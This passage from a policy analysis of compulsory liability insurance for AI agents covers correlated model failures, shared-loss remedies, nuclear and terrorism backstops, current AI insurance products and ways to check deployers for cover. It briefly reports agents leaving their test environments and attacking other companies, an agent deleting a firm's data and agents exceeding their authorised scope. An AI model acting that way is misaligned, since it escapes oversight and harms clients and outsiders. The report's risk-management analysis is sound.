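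Newer tests also suggest that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, less often than the best single model (91%). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models that judged the same items provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

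Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the similarity, because one wrong option can be especially plausible. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, avoided this by testing models on open-ended mathematics. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few of the problems may have had wrong answer keys. Still, an insurer that studied models only in pairs could badly underestimate the chance that all of them fail at once.

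It is less clear how much a firm gains by choosing a different developer. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, and Chen found a small difference in the same direction. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly they behaved after allowing for their response to the asset's true value. More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs of models, the test could have missed a modest effect.

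Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which AI agents traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, the agents kept prices closer to the asset's true value. When every agent read the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors in all-AI markets rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Each market contained only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing models would have reduced the errors, but the commentary misled all three models tested.

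None of these experiments measured insured losses, and a wrong answer in an exam is very different from a deleted database. Spreading policies across developers would help against a bad update at one of them, because its competitors' models would be unchanged. It would help much less against false information or an attack that works on every model. An insurer should therefore expect to save less than the full $24,000.

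### Who would bear the $400 million

Each way of dealing with a shared loss moves the cost to somebody else, which also changes who has a reason to prevent it.

| Remedy | Who pays for the shared fault | Effect on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude model failures | Mostly the clients | Insurers have no reason to avoid fragile models |
| Set low limits | Insurers up to the limit, then mostly clients | Insurers have less at stake |
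| Buy reinsurance | Insurers that insure other insurers | Good if they charge more for heavy reliance on one model |
| Issue catastrophe bonds | Investors | Weak, since investors know little about the models |
| Form a mutual owned by developers | All member developers | Developers have a reason to check each other |
| Make insurers join a pool | All insurers | Each has less reason to check its own customers |
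| Provide a public backstop | Taxpayers, above a threshold | Weak unless those it protects pay for it |

The effect on prevention can be large. Suppose the approval control also stops 60% of the shared losses, so that without it the model fault would hit half the firms instead of a fifth. A firm that dropped the control would add $600,000 to the expected bill in a bad year and $48,000 a year to the insurer's cost of capital. An insurer that passed this on would give the firm a far stronger reason to keep the control than the usual $12,000 discount. If someone else bears the shared loss for free, the insurer has no reason to charge the firm for it.

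A $1 million policy limit would halve the insurer's bill to $200 million, but clients would bear most of the rest.

Insurers could also reduce their loss by claiming against the developer. This should work better for a shared fault than for isolated ones because one investigation can support 200 claims. If insurers expected to recover half of the $400 million, the developer would face an average cost of $2 million a year and would spend up to that much to prevent the fault. But under contracts that cap each claim at $6,000, insurers would recover at most $1.2 million from 200 claims. They would also have to pay the full $400 million long before any court ordered the developer to repay any of it.

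### An exclusion for model failures

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at model developers. In a voluntary market, this lets an insurer sell cover for ordinary mistakes without risking bankruptcy. In an insurer-pays-first scheme, however, the exclusion would bring back the dispute that the scheme is supposed to postpone, because the client would have to wait until somebody had established whether the model or the deployer's setup caused the loss. The insurer would need much the same tests as for a claim against the developer, and Trout and colleagues concede that few claims will be large enough to justify them.

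An exclusion would also let the insurer use proof of the developer's fault to refuse to pay the client. Normally, such proof helps the insurer recover money it has already paid. The exclusion would reduce cover for ordinary losses too. If the developer were at fault in 30% of them, as in the earlier example, clients would lose $2.4 million of cover in an average year. After a shared fault, the 200 firms could pay their clients at most $40 million of the $400 million.

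A law could protect clients by letting insurers use the exclusion only against each other. The client's insurer would always pay, but if claims from one fault passed a threshold, say $50 million, it could reclaim the excess from a common pool. Experts could argue about the cause after the clients had their money, and the insurer would bear enough of the loss to care which models its customers used.

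### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

The $32,000 charge assumes that the $400 million covers only this risk. A reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, can use the same money to cover several unrelated disasters. If the $400 million covered ten unrelated disasters of that size, each with a 1% yearly chance, two would strike in the same year less than once in 200 years. The cost of capital per policy would fall to about $3,200. A shared model fault can therefore still be insurable even if it hits many firms in one portfolio.

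This works if the other nine disasters are hurricanes and earthquakes, but not if they are losses on AI portfolios that depend on the same model, because one fault could then cost the reinsurer $4 billion. Reinsurers therefore need to know which models the insured agents use, but Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors, who receive interest and lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. The money is set aside in advance, so insurers can rely on it, but this makes the bonds expensive. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* explains that nobody has issued one for this kind of AI failure because there is no accepted trigger for payment. A bond that paid whenever a developer withdrew a model might pay after a harmless change and pay nothing after an unnoticed fault.

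### Mutuals and compulsory pools

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Starting in 1855, shipowners founded mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs when ordinary insurers would not cover their new liabilities. Afroze reports that twelve such clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. They share claims above $10 million, buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and can call on members to pay for losses up to about $9 billion.

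Afroze's compulsory pools for AI would copy these layers, with both developers and deployers as members. Each industry's pool would bear claims up to $50 million, all the pools would share losses from $50 million to $500 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that. Most of the $400 million loss in the example would fall in the shared layer. After paying victims, a pool would recover money from members whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm.

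Trout and colleagues favour a mutual for the developers of the most advanced models. Its members would pay for each other's disasters, so they would have a reason to inspect each other and fund safety research together. But a group with few members cannot spread losses widely, and sharing losses weakens each member's incentive to prevent its own. If three developers shared the $400 million equally, the one at fault would pay only $133 million. Preventing the fault would be worth $4 million a year to the three together but only $1.3 million to that developer. The mutual could correct this by charging members according to inspections, or by recovering from the member at fault, as Afroze suggests. Independent engineers would need to do the inspections, since competitors would not want to show each other their models.

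A compulsory pool of insurers similarly weakens each insurer's incentive to check its customers. An insurer with a tenth of the market would pay $40 million after the fault, whether or not its own customers used the faulty model. Making each insurer bear the first part of its own customers' losses would restore some of that incentive.

### How the United States insured nuclear power

Electric utilities would not invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses, and private insurers would not cover the plants on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved this problem with government support. Trout and colleagues describe the present system as three layers: private insurers cover about $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. Because plant owners pay for the middle layer through charges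 after an accident at any owner's plant, each has a financial reason to want its competitors to be safe.

Nuclear law directs victims' claims to the plant's operator, but Trout and colleagues explain that such a rule generally lets the operator seek repayment from its suppliers. This resembles an insurer-pays-first scheme, because victims claim in one place and the companies settle the rest later. It also lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy instead of dividing it among the operator and every supplier.

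American Nuclear Insurers and the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, hired engineers to inspect plants, and premiums varied with the engineers' reports. Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s insurers were estimating the risk of nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy, despite having little data. That is encouraging for AI, although serious nuclear accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the estimates were good or lucky.

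The charges after an accident would not work for small deployers. If the thousand firms shared a $400 million bill, each would owe $400,000, twice its total assets. Insurers or developers would have to fund that layer instead. Inspections would also have to be much more frequent, because AI models change much faster than reactors.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lives and property account for about $56 billion. They cite research that attributes most of the total to fear and the resulting change in consumer behaviour. The attacks also led insurers to exclude terrorism from their policies, so builders and airlines could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans. Major construction projects stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground until the government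 intervened.

An insurance mandate could make such a retreat worse. If insurers stopped covering agents after a major model failure, deployers would have to switch off their agents or break the law, even if those agents had worked perfectly. The legislature should therefore decide in advance who will provide cover after a disaster.

Britain set up a terrorism reinsurance scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the market. Congress created a similar federal backstop through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Trout and colleagues describe the American programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. They say the Price-Anderson system, by contrast, has earned the government modest net revenue.

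### A federal backstop for AI

The Washington think tank CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on nuclear insurance instead of terrorism insurance. Private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million in losses from a catastrophe, an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses beyond that. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes private bodies that verify AI systems, sponsored the research.

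This backstop would not help with the $400 million loss in the example, which private insurers would have to cover. But if 100,000 firms ran the same agent and the fault again hit a fifth of them, the loss would be $40 billion. If the industry pool held $20 billion, taxpayers would pay $19.5 billion.

With a 1% yearly chance of the fault, that promise would cost taxpayers an average of $195 million a year, or $1,950 per firm. Having insurers hold the same money in reserve would cost $15,600 per firm. A government can borrow after a disaster instead, so it could charge each firm about $2,000 for the guarantee and still make cover much cheaper. Taxpayers would want somewhat more for bearing the risk, but the objection that a backstop subsidises risk applies mainly to a free one.

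CSIS answers the objection by noting that the private layers keep insurers' and developers' own money at stake. It adds that if fears about insuring AI prove exaggerated, the backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing. But a free guarantee encourages risk even in years without a disaster, because insurers can leave part of the danger out of their premiums. A fee that rose with a model's risk would address this better than the private layers alone. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could ask for premiums and security measures in return for a backstop, and give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models.

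Companies may be subsidized even without a formal backstop. Governments often rescue important industries and help victims after a disaster, and companies know this. Trout and colleagues argue that promising support in advance at least lets the government set conditions.

CSIS wants Congress to introduce the backstop in stages, because nobody can responsibly decide how large it should be without data on losses. It also wants the law to define which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and who certifies the event. As a warning, CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the two sides disagreed about the meaning of an exclusion for acts of war. They settled only in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

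A backstop defined to cover only model failures would exclude losses from a court ruling that made thousands of deployers liable at once. Even with a clear definition, officials could take months to decide whether the backstop applied to a particular event. Insurers would need a public loan or an advance from the pool to pay clients in the meantime.

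## Making sure cover can be bought and uninsured victims are paid

A duty to insure becomes a ban on agents if no insurer will sell the required policy, and it does nothing for the victims of deployers that ignore it. A legislature needs to know what insurers offer before it sets a start date. It also has to decide who covers the firms that insurers refuse, and who pays victims when a deployer has no policy.

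### What insurers are leaving out

Most of today's cover for agents' mistakes is unintended. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers never priced that risk, and many now want to exclude it from their policies.

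Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm from generative AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the policy forms that most of them build on, offers three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic liability policy that businesses carry. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, if the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

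The forms define generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). Nearly every current agent runs on such a model. The words "arising out of" are also broad. In an example from *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a contractor who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim about the whole job. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

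These forms would make little difference to the invented client with a $2 million loss, because a general liability policy doesn't normally pay for purely financial harm and its standard wording doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property. A deployer whose agent deletes a client's records or misdirects a payment has to rely on cyber or errors-and-omissions cover, so exclusions in those policies, such as W.R. Berkley's AI exclusion, matter more.

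AIG, Great American, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway have also filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests, according to CSIS. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they file, and AIG said it had no plans to implement its own. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states can produce 40 records. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) uses the same count, but its headline wrongly describes the filings as policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

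Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. After agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and attacked other companies, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their policy wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying how existing cover applies rather than adding exclusions. QBE still covers conventional cyber incidents caused by AI.

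When an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify the decision as a non-cyber event. Cyber policies would then exclude many of the mistakes a mandate is meant to cover. CSIS warns that a policy defining a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what an agent does.

### What a deployer can buy

Several companies now sell or promise policies written for AI.

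| Seller | Status in early December 2026 | Intended buyers | Cover for victims | Cover for the deployer's own losses | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Offered through partner insurers | Small and midsize firms | Injury, property damage, libel and similar claims | None | Partners can approve up to $100,000 themselves |
| Armilla | On sale since April 2025 | AI start-ups to Fortune 1000 companies | Damages and legal costs after an AI system fails to perform as intended | Some regulatory costs | $25 million |
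| Cowbell | Announced, on sale from 1 January 2027 | Small and midsize US firms | Discrimination, copyright, injury and property damage | Investigation, correction, lost money and runaway usage charges | None |
| Harbor | Announced in October 2026 | Banks, insurers and other regulated companies | Not specified | Not specified | None |

HSB, part of Munich Re, offers AI liability cover that mainly fills the gap left by the new general liability exclusions. HSB's examples are a cleaning robot that hits a customer and a sprinkler that an AI system sets off by mistake. Jones's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* lists the cover as available in every state, but Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* says it depends on regulators' approval and firms can't buy it directly. The client whose money went to the wrong account would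 get nothing, because HSB covers injury and property damage but does not mention purely financial loss.

Armilla's policy comes closest to what the thousand firms would need. Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* describes a trigger broad enough to include errors and invented facts that lead to damages. Armilla also covers damage that agents cause to other people's property. Its joint arrangement with the insurer Chaucer adds $10 million of cyber cover and sets in advance which policy applies, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. A mandate would need similar rules, or a victim could be kept waiting while two insurers each said the other should pay.

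Cowbell's policy is the one most clearly aimed at small deployers. It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The published list of third-party claims does not mention purely financial loss, but *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) includes a scenario in which a bookkeeping agent files tax returns with outdated rates and the clients sue over the penalties. Whether the policy covers such losses will depend on its wording.

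Policies that combine both kinds of cover can also leave less money for victims, because the insured firm's own costs count toward the same limit. If one of the invented firms had a $2 million limit for everything and spent $300,000 of it on investigating the incident and restoring its own systems, only $1.7 million would remain for the client. The law should therefore require a separate limit for victims.

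Harbor, which has raised $10 million, plans to list a company's agents, block decisions that break the company's rules and insure the remaining risk. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) names no insurer behind the cover. Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million* describes another 2026 start-up that scores agents and insures them when they act on their own. CSIS says AIUC writes up to $50 million of cover per customer. An older AXA XL product covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so it excludes most small deployers.

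Cowbell will sell its policy on a non-admitted basis, meaning that state regulators do not approve the price or wording. If a non-admitted insurer fails, the state funds that normally protect policyholders don't usually pay its claims. Accepting only admitted policies could leave small firms with almost nothing to buy, so a legislature could accept non-admitted cover at first, provided the insurer had a strong financial rating. Without that condition, victims could be left relying on a weak insurer.

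It is too early to say whether a thousand ordinary small firms could all get the $2 million policies they would need. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for AI threats (CSIS). A mandate would turn some of that interest into sales, but it can't create the claims data that insurers lack. The safest course would be to publish the required policy wording first, and make insurance compulsory only once several insurers were selling that cover to small firms.

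### Firms that no insurer wants

Even in a healthy market, insurers refuse some customers. US states that require car insurance have long had residual markets for drivers whom insurers reject. In an assigned-risk plan, the state assigns these drivers to insurers in proportion to each insurer's share of the ordinary market. Other states let insurers pass these drivers' losses to a common pool. Residual markets now cover only around 1% of insured cars nationwide, because insurers have learned to price the risk of most bad drivers instead of refusing them.

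For agents, each insurer's share of rejected firms should depend on how much business liability insurance it sells in total. If shares depended on sales of AI cover, the few insurers willing to sell it would get all the rejected firms and might leave the market. A general insurer may know nothing about agents, but it could pay a specialist to test the firms and handle claims.

The plan's price matters more than its structure. Suppose insurers reject 50 of the thousand firms because their agents each have a 3% yearly chance of causing a $2 million loss. Each firm's expected claims are $60,000 a year, or $75,000 with expenses. If the plan charged them only $25,000, it would lose $2.5 million a year, and the other 950 firms would each have to pay about $2,600 extra. A rejected firm that earned $40,000 a year from its agent would also keep using the agent, despite its expected harm of $60,000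 a year.

At $75,000, that firm would give up its agent or make it safer, as it should. An assigned-risk plan shouldn't make a dangerous agent cheap to insure. It is therefore most useful for a firm that insurers refuse because they can't judge its risk, such as a start-up with an unusual product.

### Victims of uninsured agents

Some deployers will break the law by going uninsured, as some drivers do. The Insurance Research Council, an American industry group, estimated that 15.4% of US drivers were uninsured in 2023. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau estimates that about 300,000 uninsured vehicles are on the road on any day, which is less than 1% of the total. The two groups use different methods, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

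Britain and the United States also compensate victims of uninsured drivers differently. British motor insurers fund the Bureau, so insured motorists pay for uninsured ones through their premiums. After paying a victim, the Bureau can try to recover the money from the driver. In the United States, people mostly buy their own uninsured-motorist cover, which pays them if an uninsured driver injures them. About 20 states require it.

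A client could buy the American kind of cover against its suppliers' agents, and its insurer would have a reason to ask whether those suppliers were insured. Outsiders need a fund like the Bureau because they are unlikely to buy such cover themselves. The drivers who found no booking after the PocketOS deletion, for example, were unlikely to have insured themselves against a software company they had never heard of.

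The fund's cost depends heavily on how many firms obey the law. Suppose uninsured firms don't use the approval control, and the fund recovers all of a firm's $200,000 after each loss.

| Share of the thousand firms without insurance | Fund's expected yearly cost | Levy on each insured firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $180,000 | About $180 |
| 10% | $1.8 million | $2,000 |
| 15.4%, as for US drivers | About $2.8 million | About $3,300 |

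At the American rate, the levy would add a third to the $10,000 premium of a firm with the control. It would also give more firms a reason to drop their insurance, which would raise the levy again. A charge on model use would spread the cost more widely, because an uninsured deployer still pays its model supplier. But the charge would also apply to harmless uses, and would miss firms that run a model on their own computers.

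Compensating victims of untraced agents is harder. The Bureau pays victims of hit-and-run drivers, but generally not for property damage alone when nobody can identify the vehicle, partly because such claims are easy to invent. Most losses from an untraced agent would look like ordinary online fraud, so a fund that paid whenever a victim blamed an unknown AI would soon be covering much of the theft that happens online. The fund could reasonably pay only if independent records, such as a bank's or a hosting company's, showed that an agent had acted, and it could limit payments to individuals and small businesses.

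### Where to check for insurance

Britain's low rate of uninsured driving is due in large part to number plates. The authorities compare the vehicle register with a database of insurance policies and write to the owners of uninsured cars, and police cameras check plates on the road. AI agents have no equivalent of a number plate. The hosting company that received PocketOS's deletion order sees little difference between a command from an agent with a valid token and one from the owner's own software.

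Shipping offers a more useful comparison, because ships also cross borders and change flags. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to prove that they have liability insurance. When the United States and Europe cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply, CSIS notes, and nobody had to stop the ships at sea. Applying this approach to agents would mean working out which services could require proof of insurance, as ports do for tankers.

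| Where to check | Agents it would catch | Agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Most agents, since three developers supply most models | Those on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
| Payment networks | Those that move money, whatever model they use | Those that delete data or publish libels, or pay through a person's login |
| App stores | Those sold as finished products | Those that firms build for themselves |
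| Procurement | Those of suppliers to governments and large companies | Those that serve small clients or harm outsiders |
| A register of agent identities | Those that identify themselves to other services | Those that pass for people or ordinary software |

Procurement is the easiest place to start. Many business customers already refuse suppliers without proof of insurance, so a government could require insurance for AI agents in its standard contracts without passing a law. But this approach protects the clients who least need help.

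A check by the model developer would reach far more firms. The developer could ask for a policy number before letting an account use tools that delete data or move money, and the insurer could notify it automatically if the policy lapsed. This would have caught an uninsured firm in PocketOS's position. The developer can't always tell what a tool does, however. It would also lose customers if its competitors didn't check, so the duty would have to apply to all developers. The duty would give three companies more power over who may use agents, so a wrongly blocked firm would need a quick way to appeal.

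Payment networks could catch some of the agents that avoid those developers. Visa and Mastercard introduced systems in 2025 that help merchants recognise agents making purchases, and a network could link an agent's credential in such a system to an insurance policy. A bank would then apply a low payment limit to any agent without a linked policy. A deployer can get around this limit by giving its agent a human's password.

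A general register would help most but be the hardest to build. Each agent would carry a digital credential identifying its deployer and insurer, and other services could refuse agents without one. Insurance should cover the deployer, not each agent, because a firm can start fifty copies of an agent in a minute and delete them an hour later. The register would also record which companies deal with each other, so it should show a service only that a valid policy exists, and disclose the deployer's name only after a loss.

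Fines would have to provide the remaining incentive to buy cover. A firm that skips both the $10,000 policy and the $8,000 control saves $18,000 a year and expects to lose only $2,000 of its own assets. With a $50,000 fine, the authorities would need to catch about one offender in three each year to make skipping both unprofitable. A check that automatically cuts off uninsured agents would work much better than occasional inspections.

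### Small firms and deployment elsewhere

Compulsory cover is a heavier burden for small firms because some of an insurer's costs are the same for every policy. For example, a firm that uses the control and whose agent takes a tenth as many risky actions as the others might have expected claims of only $800 a year. If each policy costs $4,000 to sell and manage, the firm pays $4,800, most of which covers those fixed costs. The law could exempt agents that can do little damage, or let an app store or trade association buy one policy for many small firms and charge each firm according to its risk.

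Some firms will also try to avoid the rule by running an open-weight model themselves or by using a host in a country that doesn't check. Suppose 100 of the thousand firms did this and, with less supervision, doubled their risk to 2% a year. They would cause $4 million of expected harm, and the 900 insured firms with the control would cause $7.2 million. The total would be $11.2 million, compared with $20 million without a mandate. The mandate would increase expected harm only if more than three in eight firms avoided it and doubled their risk.

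Without a fund, the victims of those 100 firms would still be about $3.6 million short each year. Foreign deployers are the hardest to make pay. European motor insurers solved a similar problem with the Green Card system. When a visiting driver causes an accident, a bureau in the victim's country pays the claim and recovers the money from the driver's insurer or home bureau. Countries with similar mandates could do the same for agents. If a deployer's home country has no mandate, the victim's country could still require its own banks and large companies to deal only with insured agents, but it could do little about agents that can operate without those banks and companies.
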